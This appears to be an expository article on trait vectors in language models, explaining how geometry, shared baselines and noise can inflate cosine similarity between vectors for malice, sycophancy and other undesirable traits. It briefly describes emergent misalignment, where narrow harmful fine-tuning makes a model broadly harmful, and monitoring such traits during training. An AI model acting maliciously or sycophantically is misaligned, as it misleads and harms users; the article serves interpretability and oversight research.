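# Geometric causes of high cosine similarity between trait vectors in language models

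## Trait vectors and the claim that undesirable traits share a direction

A trait vector is a list of numbers that researchers compute from a language model's internal state to represent a behavioral trait, such as malice, dishonesty or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Researchers use trait vectors to watch for a trait while a model is running, to strengthen or weaken it, and to pick out training data that might instill it. When they compare the vectors for undesirable traits, they sometimes find that the vectors point in much the same direction. This may be because the model has a general representation of bad behavior, but the similarity can also come from how researchers build the vectors or from the uneven shape of the space the vectors lie in.

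### How a trait becomes a vector

A language model processes and generates text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current language models are transformers, which keep a vector called the residual stream at each token position. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers and activations of 5,120 coordinates, so a 200-token answer produces 9,600 activations.

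Researchers mostly look for traits as directions in these vectors. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) traces the idea to word embeddings, the vectors that earlier systems assigned to whole words. Adding and subtracting these embeddings turned out to correspond to changes in meaning. Later work found directions for truthfulness, refusal and sentiment inside transformers. Moving an activation along such a direction changes how strongly the model expresses the behavior.

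The usual way to find the direction is a subtraction. Let m₊ be the mean activation when the model shows the trait and m₋ the mean activation in some comparison condition. The trait vector is

v = m₊ − m₋

and the comparison condition is the baseline. When someone adds v, suitably scaled, to the activations of a running model, the same vector goes by the name of steering vector.

Averaging over many texts is meant to cancel random variation between them, but it preserves any consistent difference between the two conditions. If malicious answers are also shorter or more theatrical, the malice vector will include brevity or theatricality. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) computes a direction from 50 pairs of misaligned and aligned responses. The direction may encode differences in content or style, so the paper uses it as a tool for tracing and not as a direct measure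 of misalignment.

To compare two trait vectors, researchers use cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of the lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. It doesn't depend on length, so the vectors for a faint trait and a strong one can have a cosine similarity of 1.

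Suppose activations had three coordinates instead of thousands. Malicious answers have a mean activation of (3, 5, 10) and their baseline has a mean of (2, 1, 2), so the malice vector is the difference, (1, 4, 8). For sycophancy, the two means are (−1, 3, 9) and (3, 2, 1), so the vector is (−4, 1, 8). The dot product is −4 + 4 + 64 = 64. Both vectors have length 9, so the cosine is 64/81, or about 0.79, which is an angle of about 38 degrees. The first two coordinates' contributions cancel, so the similarity comes entirely from the third. That coordinate might track something malice and sycophancy really have in common or just the length of the answers, and the cosine alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

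### The persona-vectors recipe

Much of the recent work on traits follows a procedure from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). *Persona Vectors* concentrates on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), but the procedure accepts any trait that someone can describe briefly.

1. A capable language model receives the trait's name and description. It writes five pairs of system prompts, which are instructions placed ahead of a conversation, along with 40 questions that might bring the trait out and a set of scoring instructions. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, reprint the template they used for this step. In its example for "impolite", the positive prompt asks for harsh responses and the negative prompt asks for polite and respectful ones.

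2. The model under study answers the questions, once under each prompt. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, crossed ten prompts with 40 questions and so collected 400 responses per trait. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted their vectors from 20 questions and held back another 20 for testing.

3. A separate model acts as judge and scores each response from 0 to 100 for the trait. Karny and colleagues kept responses to the positive prompts only if they scored above 50, and responses to the negative prompts only if they scored below 50. In *Persona Matters* (2026) a response also needs a coherence score of at least 50. The filter matters because a model that has been told to be malicious may simply refuse, and without a filter the refusals would go into the average for malice.

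4. For each surviving response, the researchers average the activations over all response tokens. They then average across responses, separately for the positive and negative sides, and subtract. This gives one vector per layer.

5. They test the vector by steering: they add it at a chosen layer while the model answers new questions, and the judge scores whether the trait has become stronger.

In the template that Lu and colleagues reprint, the negative instruction must tell the model to avoid the trait and "instead exhibit the opposing behavior". A malice vector from this recipe therefore runs from active benevolence to malice, with ordinary answering somewhere in between. Short accounts of the recipe tend to leave out the opposing behavior. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), for instance, describes the subtraction as between responses that exhibit the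 trait and responses that do not.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues rewrote the prompts as character sketches so that they would work on models without instruction training. The opposite of their evil character has a strong ethical compass and gives constructive advice, the opposite of the rude one is warm and patient, and the opposite of the sycophant is honest and careful with the truth. These read like descriptions of one decent person. The opposites of different vices may therefore lie close together, in which case the vices' vectors could share a component even though each trait has its own negative prompts.

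Successful steering only partly establishes what a vector represents. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested a closely related method on 36 multiple-choice datasets with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Steering worked on average, but for about a third of the samples it pushed the model's answer the wrong way. Steering also tests the vector as a whole, so a vector that is half malice and half answer length can still make a model more malicious.

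### Four kinds of baseline

In the three-coordinate example, changing the sycophancy baseline from (3, 2, 1) to (3, 2, 9) changes the sycophancy vector to (−4, 1, 0) and lowers its cosine with the malice vector from 0.79 to 0, even though the sycophantic answers are the same. Any claim about the similarity of trait vectors therefore depends on the choice of baselines. Researchers use, or could use, four fairly different kinds.

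The persona-vectors recipe subtracts the trait's opposite pole. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) does the same, using 200 sentence pairs for each Big Five personality trait, with one sentence showing the high pole and the other the low pole. The paper gets its vector for low conscientiousness by flipping the sign of the vector for high conscientiousness, so the two have a cosine of −1 by construction, whatever the model does internally. An opposite-pole baseline differs from trait to trait, but perhaps not by much, as the character sketches suggest.

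A stricter comparison pairs each text that shows the trait with a neutral twin, a text of similar length and structure on the same topic that shows neither the trait nor its opposite. *Persona Non Grata* matches its pairs in length, topic and syntax, but does not use neutral partners. Nadaf has the model read the same response twice, once after a system prompt that presents the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that presents the same speaker as cautious, so the wording of the response cannot explain any difference between the two readings. This still compares two opposite traits, though. A neutral twin would need a prompt that presents the speaker as neither reckless nor cautious.

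Another option is to compare every trait with the same neutral or default condition. Lu and colleagues collected 1,200 default responses from each model, some with no system prompt and the rest under plain instructions such as to respond as itself. They used these responses only to contrast the default assistant with the average of many role-played characters, and they built their 240 trait vectors by contrasting opposite poles of each trait. Subtracting the default mean from each trait's mean instead would give vectors that all contain the same subtracted term, so any peculiarity of the default responses would enter every vector.

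The last baseline is the original model before fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. The researcher trains a model to show a trait, runs the old and new versions on the same prompts, and subtracts the old mean activation from the new one. The difference includes the trait and any other effects of the training. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) uses behavioral scores to show how much these other effects can matter. The researchers tried to strengthen 24 traits one at a time, through prompts and through training, and scored the models on all the other traits before and after. The models also changed in characteristic ways that did not depend on the targeted trait. Hunter and colleagues call this drift. In Qwen3.5-9B, it moved the model back toward its base version, the model before it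 was trained to act as an assistant.

### The convergence claim and its rival

The claim that undesirable traits share a direction is based on the cosine similarity between each pair of their vectors. High cosines mean that the vectors have a large component in common, and the claim is that this component is a "bad" direction shared by malice, sycophancy and other undesirable traits. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) presents a version of this claim with seven traits. Honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) form one cluster, and sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence form the other. The researchers sorted the traits into good and bad themselves, and confidence is a debatable member of the second cluster.

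If trait vectors have high cosine similarity, it follows almost directly from the arithmetic that they share a common component. It is much harder to show that this component represents badness rather than something else the texts or the procedures have in common. It is even harder to show that the model relies on the component when it misbehaves, because that requires intervening on the model as well as comparing angles.

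A shared direction for undesirable traits would help explain why misbehavior spreads. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, makes it harmful on unrelated questions too. Nadaf distinguishes two accounts. On the inference account, bad training data serves as evidence about the kind of author the model is imitating, and the updated estimate of that author affects the model's behavior everywhere. On the accumulation account, training adjusts whatever directions serve the narrow task, and some of them happen to affect other behavior. Only the inference account holds that the link between narrow and broad misbehavior exists before fine-tuning, so finding a shared direction in the original model would support it.

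Whether undesirable traits share a direction affects how developers can monitor and correct a model. If they do, a developer could watch a single quantity during training, and correcting one trait might reduce several others. Otherwise, a monitor built for malice could miss dishonesty. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about superintelligence, gives a mildly favorable assessment of emergent misalignment because tuning a model to behave well in one respect may improve it in many. The same page questions whether a "goodness" direction would point at real goodness if a far more capable system pursued it to the end, and adds that a model can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it.

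The rival explanation is that the similarity comes from the geometry of activations and the procedure used to extract the vectors, rather than from a bad direction. Activations are not spread evenly around zero. Their average can lie far from the origin, and they can vary much more along some directions than others, so even vectors for unrelated concepts may be similar. The procedure can add similarity if every vector has the same baseline subtracted, or if every positive prompt asks the model to play an unusual character and every negative prompt asks it to behave nicely. All the vectors then contain that shared difference, whatever the trait. The same applies to drift measured against the original model. A real common component may still account for part of the similarity in the same set of vectors, and it remains unclear how much of a given cosine the geometry and the procedure would have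 produced without one.

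## Nonzero means, rogue dimensions and uneven variance in activations

Researchers use "anisotropy" to describe both activations with a mean far from zero and activations whose variance is concentrated in a few directions. If the first coordinate were always 500 and the others varied slightly around zero, the mean would be far from zero and the variance nearly even. If the first coordinate swung between −500 and 500 instead, the mean would be zero and almost all the variance would lie in one direction. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) separates the two by subtracting the mean from its text embeddings before measuring their spread, because the mean direction dominates the measurements otherwise.

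The difference matters for trait vectors because subtracting a baseline removes a constant mean but leaves uneven variance in place.

### Similarity between unrelated words

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine similarity between the vectors for randomly chosen words in the early language models ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. The average would be 0 if the vectors pointed in all directions equally. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 through 8 and almost 1 in the last of the 12 layers. Ethayarajh describes the vectors as lying in a narrow cone.

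A raw cosine therefore means little unless we know the average cosine between random words in the same layer. If that average is 0.99, two uses of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are less similar than two random words typically are. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the random-word average from each similarity score. Cosine can also understate similarity, as *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) found for frequent words in BERT when it compared cosines with human judgments.

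A simple model shows how a nonzero mean produces these averages. Suppose each activation is h = μ + x, where μ is the same for all tokens and x varies independently around zero with total variance T. The dot product of two activations then averages ‖μ‖², and the squared length of each averages ‖μ‖² + T, so the typical cosine is about

‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + T)

An average of 0.6 means that μ supplies about 60 percent of the squared length of a typical activation.

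Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, worked out which coordinates the similarity comes from. Cosine similarity is a sum over coordinates, and coordinate i contributes

uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each coordinate's contribution to cosine similarity over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, in four transformers with 768 coordinates each. A few coordinates supplied nearly all of the total, whereas each would supply about 0.13 percent if all contributed equally. They call these few coordinates rogue dimensions.

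| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from largest coordinate | Share from largest three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.64 | 28% | 81% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 95% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Word2Vec (static word embeddings) | 0.13 | 3% | 8% |

In XLNet's final layer, the coordinate that contributes most to the average cosine similarity has a mean of 180, while the other coordinates average about −0.08. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five largest contributors, the average cosine fell to 0.25 or less in every layer of every model. They conclude that the narrow cone comes from a few coordinates rather than the whole space.

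They also tested whether the rogue dimensions only raise all cosines by a similar amount or also determine which pairs look similar. They removed the top coordinates, recomputed the cosines, and measured how much of the variance in the original cosines the new ones explained. In GPT-2's last layer, the new cosines explained 82 percent of the variance after the largest coordinate was removed, even though that coordinate contributes three quarters of the average cosine. After the top three were removed, they explained only 23 percent. This suggests that the largest coordinate mostly adds a similar amount to every cosine, while the next two cause much of the variation between pairs. In XLNet's last layer, a single coordinate both raises the cosines and causes most of their variation, since removing it left only about 3 percent of the variance explained.

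These are small models by current standards, but later measurements also find positive averages. *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors* (Luisto, 2025) compared the input embeddings of 13 models, mostly from the same generation, before any layer had processed them. The average cosine ranged from 0.02 to 0.53. *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) studied three recent systems that generate both text and images. In the middle layers of UniAR, the average cosine is 0.75 between two random text activations, 0.74 between two random image activations, and 0.65 between a text activation and an image activation. The same three averages are 0.51, 0.50 and 0.42 in Liquid, and 0.36, 0.45 and 0.17 in Emu3.5. The size of the effect varies a lot between models, so a figure from one model is a poor guide to another.

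### Massive activations and their origin

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found a more extreme pattern in larger models. They use "activation" to mean a single number at a single token, not the whole vector, and call it massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. For a short input, at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations in one layer of LLaMA2-7B are massive. The largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. They occur in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first period or line break. In Mixtral-8x7B, the largest activation is 7,100, and massive activations also appear at words such as "and" and "of".

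Massive activations differ from outlier features, which are coordinates with large values at many tokens. Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of them at a coordinate that holds massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), summarizing earlier work, notes that massive activations appear within a single layer in the two LLaMA2 models but build up gradually over many layers in Phi-2 and OPT.

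Sun and colleagues trace massive activations to attention, the step that adds information from earlier tokens to each token's representation. The attention weights for each token must add up to 1, even when the earlier tokens contain nothing useful. Tokens with massive activations receive most of this weight and contribute nearly the same vector every time, which amounts to adding a constant. To test this explanation, they trained a version of GPT-2 with extra learnable parameters that could supply the constant directly. The massive activations disappeared, and the model performed as well as the standard version. This is good evidence for the explanation in a small GPT-2, but they did not repeat the experiment with a larger model.

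Other explanations concern anisotropy more broadly. Timkey and van Schijndel list three from contemporaneous work: the frequency of tokens in the training data, the scaling factors in layer normalization (a step that rescales activations between computations), and the vectors that encode a token's position. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, add the training objective and the attention mechanism. They propose that training strengthens a small set of directions. They fitted low-dimensional subspaces to activations at several points during training and found that these subspaces received a larger share of the gradient, the signal that updates the model, than control subspaces of the same size. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the embeddings of frequent tokens also moved less during training than those of rare tokens, with a correlation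 of about −0.5, but the pattern was much weaker in EuroBERT. These accounts may well all be partly right, since a few enormous values and a general tendency toward a few directions could have different causes.

### Whether rogue dimensions affect behavior

High cosines between trait vectors are weak evidence about a model's behavior if the model hardly uses the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether models use these coordinates, called rogue dimensions, by setting one coordinate at a time to zero in the last four layers and measuring the change in predictions. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing rogue dimensions made almost no difference. In BERT, the mismatch between a coordinate's effect on cosine similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller, and removing a rogue dimension often changed the predictions more than removing an ordinary one. The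 rogue dimensions mostly tracked periods and the first position in the text, which suggests they play a fairly minor role.

Sun and colleagues found an apparently opposite result. When they set the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, the model's prediction error became infinite and its average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69 to 37 percent. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values had no effect. They also cite earlier findings that zeroing outlier weights in the layer normalization of GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B causes a catastrophic drop in performance. In LLaMA2-13B, those weights are at one of the two coordinates that hold massive activations.

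Part of the disagreement comes from where the researchers intervened. Sun and colleagues changed LLaMA2-7B at layer 2, where the massive activations first appear, so the change could disrupt almost all of the model's computation. Timkey and van Schijndel changed only the last four layers of their models, which left little computation to disrupt.

A second intervention by Sun and colleagues is more informative for trait vectors. They replaced each massive activation with its average over 100 texts instead of with zero, and neither the prediction error nor the accuracy changed noticeably. LLaMA2-7B therefore depends on the average of these values, but the test found no sign that it depends on the variation around that average. Because the test used ordinary text and standard benchmarks, it could have missed a small effect on malice or sycophancy.

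*Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) gives a more general reason not to treat geometric similarity as behavioral similarity. In the models it studies, disturbing the activations along a small set of directions harms predictions orders of magnitude more than disturbing them along the rest. The effective number of sensitive directions grows toward the later layers but stays far below the number of coordinates. Cosine similarity doesn't account for these differences in sensitivity, so two trait vectors can be nearly parallel because of large components that have little effect on what the model writes.

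The dominant directions may still be useful. Bernas and colleagues review arguments that anisotropy is partly beneficial, because using few dimensions may help a model generalize. Removing the high-variance directions before comparing trait vectors may therefore remove something the traits really share.

### A constant mean cancels

Any constant that the trait mean m₊ and the baseline mean m₋ both contain disappears when one is subtracted from the other. Write m₊ = μ + a and m₋ = μ + b, where μ is the common part. Then

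v = m₊ − m₋ = (μ + a) − (μ + b) = a − b

and the trait vector does not depend on μ at all, however large it is.

In the earlier three-coordinate example, the malicious answers had a mean of (3, 5, 10) and the sycophantic answers a mean of (−1, 3, 9). The cosine between these raw means is 0.92. Adding 100 to the third coordinate of every activation raises this cosine to 0.999. But it also adds 100 to the third coordinate of each baseline, so the malice and sycophancy vectors remain (1, 4, 8) and (−4, 1, 8), and their cosine remains 0.79.

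Zeng and colleagues make the same point about their steering vectors, which are also differences of means, and their measurements support it. For each of eight concepts, they compared a vector built from text with one built from images. In UniAR's middle layers, the cosines for size, depth and left-right position are −0.02, 0.03 and −0.02, although raw text and image activations in the same layers have an average cosine of 0.65. High similarity among all of a model's activations is therefore not enough reason to dismiss similarity between its trait vectors.

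The constant cancels only if it is the same in both conditions, and rogue dimensions can make it differ. Suppose one token in each response has the value 7,000 in some coordinate, about the largest value in Mixtral-8x7B, and the other tokens have values near zero there. If malicious responses have 100 tokens and baseline responses have 200, the averages over tokens are 70 and 35. The trait vector then has a component of 35 that reflects only response length, while the median size of a coordinate in this model is 0.3.

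How often this happens depends on the model. In LLaMA2-13B, massive activations occur only at the first token of the whole input, which the persona-vectors recipe excludes because it averages only over response tokens. Coordinates that track punctuation are harder to avoid, because two sets of answers will rarely have exactly the same proportion of periods.

### Uneven variance does not cancel

A coordinate that varies a lot between texts will usually also differ between two sets of texts, and this difference remains after the subtraction. A short calculation gives the difference's effect on cosine similarity.

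Let u and v be the difference vectors for two unrelated concepts, modeled as independent random vectors with mean zero and the same covariance matrix S. The diagonal entries of S are the variances of the coordinates. The trace of a matrix, written tr, is the sum of its diagonal entries.

1. Because u and v are independent and each has mean zero, their dot product u · v averages 0.

2. The variance of the dot product is the average of (u · v)², which works out to tr(S²).

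3. The squared length of each vector averages tr(S), so the product of the two lengths is roughly tr(S).

4. Dividing the standard deviation of the dot product by the typical product of lengths gives the approximate standard deviation of the cosine:

√tr(S²) / tr(S)

The average cosine stays near 0, and is exactly 0 if every difference vector is as likely as its opposite.

This standard deviation has a simple interpretation. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances along the principal directions of S, the perpendicular directions along which the differences vary independently of one another in the sense of having no correlation. The participation ratio is

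PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² = tr(S)² / tr(S²)

so the standard deviation of the cosine is about 1/√PR. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) describes the participation ratio as the number of equally active dimensions that would reproduce the same spectrum. With d coordinates and equal variance in every direction, it equals d, and the standard deviation is the familiar 1/√d. If all the variance lies in one direction, it equals 1.

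If one of 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates has variance 1,000 and the others have variance 1, then tr(S) is 1,000 + 4,095 = 5,095 and tr(S²) is 1,000,000 + 4,095 = 1,004,095. The participation ratio is about 26, and the standard deviation of the cosine is about 0.2. With equal variances, the standard deviation would be 1/64, or about 0.016. A single coordinate with about a fifth of the total variance therefore makes the standard deviation more than ten times as large.

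The figure of 0.2 is an approximation that treats the lengths of the vectors as fixed. A vector with a large value in the dominant coordinate is also longer, which reduces its cosines. For normally distributed differences, a more exact calculation gives about 0.16. A cosine of 0.3 between unrelated concepts is then about two standard deviations from zero, which is unremarkable when someone compares many pairs. If all coordinates had equal variance, the same cosine would be 19 standard deviations from zero and practically impossible.

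Collecting more responses per trait doesn't necessarily help. If two trait vectors contained only sampling noise, averaging over four times as many independent responses would divide every variance by four but leave the participation ratio unchanged, so the cosine would be just as widely spread. More data helps only by making the real difference between conditions large compared with the noise.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) gives a measured example of a widened spread, using the vectors that individual layers of a Llama model add to its 4,096-dimensional residual stream. Each layer's vectors lie mostly within about 500 to 800 dimensions. Cosines between the contributions of adjacent layers at different tokens have a mean of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033, which is about twice the value for equal variances and corresponds to roughly 940 effective dimensions.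 The spread widens far less than in the worked example, and these vectors are single layers' contributions, not trait vectors.

The problem may persist in larger models even though they have more coordinates. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) measured participation ratios in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, for subspaces that distinguish between groups of prompts. The ratios did not rise with the number of coordinates. If the same holds for trait vectors, 1/√d increasingly underestimates the real spread as models grow.

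All these measurements are proxies for the covariance of differences between unrelated concepts, which the derivation requires. Activations may vary strongly from token to token in directions along which concepts hardly differ, in which case their participation ratio would overstate how widely concept differences are spread across dimensions. It could also understate this spread. To judge how surprising a cosine is without this uncertainty, a researcher can build difference vectors for unrelated concepts in the same model and measure their cosines directly.

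### What the signs of the cosines reveal

Uneven variance makes large cosines of either sign common. If unrelated difference vectors are equally likely to point either way along a dominant direction, their cosines will be large and negative about as often as large and positive.

This helps in interpreting the results of Zeng and colleagues. The other five of their eight concepts have cosines between 0.14 and 0.60 in UniAR's middle layers. They compare these with the 1/√d standard deviation of 0.016, which puts the smallest of the five 9 standard deviations from zero. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it would be less than one standard deviation from zero. However, all five cosines are positive, which would have only a 1 in 32 chance of happening if the signs were random and independent. The signs therefore support a real alignment between text and image vectors even if 0.016 is too small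 a standard deviation.

Unrelated trait vectors are less likely to all have positive cosines with one another when there are more of them. Suppose a single direction dominates so completely that it determines the sign of every cosine. Then n unrelated vectors all have positive cosines with one another only if they point the same way along that direction, which has a probability of 2¹⁻ⁿ. This is 1 in 4 for three traits, 1 in 64 for seven, and about 1 in 8 million for 24. If many dimensions had equal variances instead, the signs of the three cosines among three traits would be nearly independent, and the probability would be about 1 in 8. So if evil, sycophancy and hallucination, the three traits at the center of *Persona Vectors*, all had positive cosines with one another, the signs alone would be weak evidence that they share anything.

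The calculation assumes that the difference vectors average zero, so it cannot explain positive cosines throughout a large set. Cosines like these require an average far from zero, which means that the vectors share a component. That component could come from the traits or from anything else that consistently separates the trait responses from their baselines.

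## Why vectors built against the same baseline point the same way

Subtracting the same baseline from every trait mean gives all the trait vectors a common component, which runs from the baseline to the average of the trait means. This component makes the vectors similar even if the traits are unrelated. The size of the effect depends on how far the baseline is from the trait means compared with how far the trait means are from one another.

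### The expected cosine

Suppose the mean activation for trait i is

mᵢ = c + tᵢ

where c is the center of all the trait means and tᵢ is what sets trait i apart. The tᵢ are independent, average zero and have an average squared length of T. Every trait has the same baseline b, which lies at a squared distance D = ‖c − b‖² from the center. The trait vectors are then

vᵢ = mᵢ − b = (c − b) + tᵢ

and the expected cosine follows in three steps.

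1. The dot product of two trait vectors is D plus three terms that each contain tᵢ, tⱼ or both. Those three terms average 0, so the dot product averages D.

2. The squared length of each vector averages D + T.

3. Dividing the first average by the second gives an approximate cosine of

D / (D + T)

When T = 4, the cosine is 0.2 if D = 1, 0.5 if D = 4, and 0.75 if D = 12. The formula is the same as the earlier one for raw activations, ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + T), with the offset c − b in place of the mean μ. Subtracting a baseline therefore removes the mean that all activations share, but it leaves a new offset unless the baseline lies at the center of the trait means.

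This matters even when the baseline is an ordinary point from the same cloud as the trait means, so that D is about equal to T. In a cloud with many effective dimensions, independent points are all roughly the same distance apart. The baseline and any two trait means therefore form a nearly equilateral triangle, so the angle at the baseline is about 60 degrees and its cosine is about 0.5. With fewer effective dimensions, the individual cosines vary more around this value.

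Even opposite traits can have similar vectors. Suppose kindness and cruelty lie on opposite sides of a center, along a direction perpendicular to the offset between the baseline and that center. Their expected cosine is (D − T) / (D + T), where D is the squared length of the offset and T is the squared distance of each trait from the center. With D = 12 and T = 4, this is 0.5. A researcher who computed vectors only for vices would find high cosines and might attribute them to vice, although the vectors for virtues would contain the same offset.

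Giving each trait its own baseline lowers the cosine similarity only if the baselines differ from one another. Suppose the traits and the baselines scatter independently around their own centers, with squared spreads T and B, and let D be the squared distance between the two centers. The expected cosine is then D / (D + T + B), or 0.6 for D = 12 and T = B = 4. The persona-vectors recipe may be close to this case, because the opposite poles it uses as baselines can resemble one another. Neutral twins reduce D instead, because the subtraction cancels whatever each twin shares with its partner. When fine-tuned models share a drift away from their original model, that drift also acts as a shared offset.

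### One control for several treatments

A version of this problem arises in statistics when several treatments are compared with the same control. In *A Multiple Comparison Procedure for Comparing Several Treatments with a Control*, Dunnett (1955) gives the example of testing three chemical processes for strengthening fabric against the standard process. Dunnett pointed out that the three comparisons, which an earlier method had treated as independent, are correlated because they all use the same control mean. If that mean is too low by chance, every treatment looks better than it is. With equal numbers of observations in each group, the correlation between any two comparisons is 0.5.

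The correlation falls as the control group grows. If the control group is k times as large as each treatment group, the correlation is 1/(1 + k). To make the comparisons more precise, Dunnett recommends a control group about √p times as large as each treatment group, where p is the number of treatments. With nine treatments, the control group would be about three times as large as each treatment group, and the correlation would be about 0.25.

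*Pearls and perils of an implantable defibrillator trial using a common control* (Kudenchuk and Hallstrom, 2008) describes how a shared control may have misled readers of a medical trial. The trial compared a drug and an implanted defibrillator with the same placebo group in patients with heart failure. The defibrillator reduced deaths by 23 percent overall, and the drug had no significant effect. Yet both treatments looked worse in patients with more advanced heart failure than in other patients. Across the trial's subgroups, the two treatments' results had a correlation of 0.92, compared with about 0.55 expected from the shared control.

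Kudenchuk and Hallstrom think chance variation in the placebo group is the more likely explanation. When they compared the two treatments directly, without the placebo group, the difference between the groups of patients was no longer significant. Their argument is not conclusive, since a correlation as high as 0.92 would be somewhat surprising under their explanation (p = 0.052). But for trait vectors too, agreement between two results is weaker evidence when they share a baseline than when each has its own.

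Dunnett's 0.5 and the 0.5 from the equilateral triangle come from similar arithmetic but have different causes. Dunnett's correlation comes from errors in estimating the control mean, so more observations of the control reduce the correlation. The offset c − b is a difference between the true means, so more data doesn't change it.

### Shared sampling noise

Trait vectors can contain both effects. Let W be the total variance within a condition, meaning the variance of single-response activations around the condition's mean, summed over all coordinates. With n independent baseline responses, the estimated baseline mean misses the true one by an average squared distance of W/n. All the trait vectors contain this same error, so it adds to their dot products as if it were part of the offset. With m responses per trait, the expected cosine is about

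(D + W/n) / (D + T + W/n + W/m)

The last term appears only in the denominator because each trait mean has its own error.

Suppose there is no offset, T is 4 and W is 200. With 50 responses in each condition, W/n and W/m are both 4, and the expected cosine is 4/12, or about 0.33. Increasing the number of baseline responses to 5,000 lowers W/n to 0.04 and the expected cosine to about 0.005. The table compares several designs with and without an offset.

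| Baseline responses | Responses per trait | Expected cosine, D = 0 | Expected cosine, D = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, the same for every trait | 50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 50 per trait, 25 of them in common | 50 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 50 per trait, none in common | 50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 5,000, the same for every trait | 50 | 0.005 | 0.34 |
| 5,000, the same for every trait | 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Giving each trait its own baseline responses, even from the same baseline condition, removes the shared noise but leaves the offset. If traits share only some of their baseline responses, some of the shared noise remains. *Designs for adding a treatment arm to an ongoing clinical trial* analyzes the equivalent case in medicine, where a treatment added late shares only some of its controls with the earlier ones. Only the controls that two comparisons have in common contribute to their correlation.

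A researcher with limited data can also split the data for every condition into two halves, build each vector separately from each half, and compare the malice vector from one half with the sycophancy vector from the other. The halves must be independent in every respect that could affect the vectors. If both contain answers to the same 20 questions, for example, peculiarities of those questions will affect the vectors from both halves.

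Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, ran a version of this check on emotions in Moshi, a speech model that can listen and talk at once. He fed the model recordings of ten actors speaking in an angry, happy, sad, surprised or neutral voice, with 800 clips per category, and subtracted the neutral mean from each of the other four means. He split the data by speaker so that no voice appeared in both halves. He estimated that shared speakers accounted for about a third of the similarity between emotions. The remaining cosines were still high, at 0.60 between anger and surprise and 0.59 between happiness and surprise.

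### Noise that hides similarity

Independent noise instead pulls the cosine toward 0, because it makes both vectors longer without, on average, changing their dot product. In the table, baselines with no responses in common give a cosine of 0.25 when D is 4, whereas the true means would give 0.50.

Two independent estimates of the same vector reveal how strong this effect is. If the true vector has squared length S and each estimate adds noise with squared length E, their expected cosine is

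r = S / (S + E)

The cosine between vectors for two different traits shrinks by the same factor if the vectors are equally noisy and their errors are independent. If their factors are r₁ and r₂ instead, the cosine shrinks by a factor of √(r₁r₂).

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, measured r for 1,036 concepts in three families of models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. They had language models write pairs of stories, one showing a concept such as honesty and the other its opposite, and took the difference between the mean activations of the two sides. With 8 stories on each side, two independent vectors for the same concept had a typical cosine of 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories it was 0.91 to 0.93. The formula gives the same range when applied to the 8-story result, since 16 times as many stories should reduce E by a factor of 16. Vectors from two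 halves of the full set of 1,000 stories had a cosine of 0.994 to 0.995, a little above the formula's 0.98.

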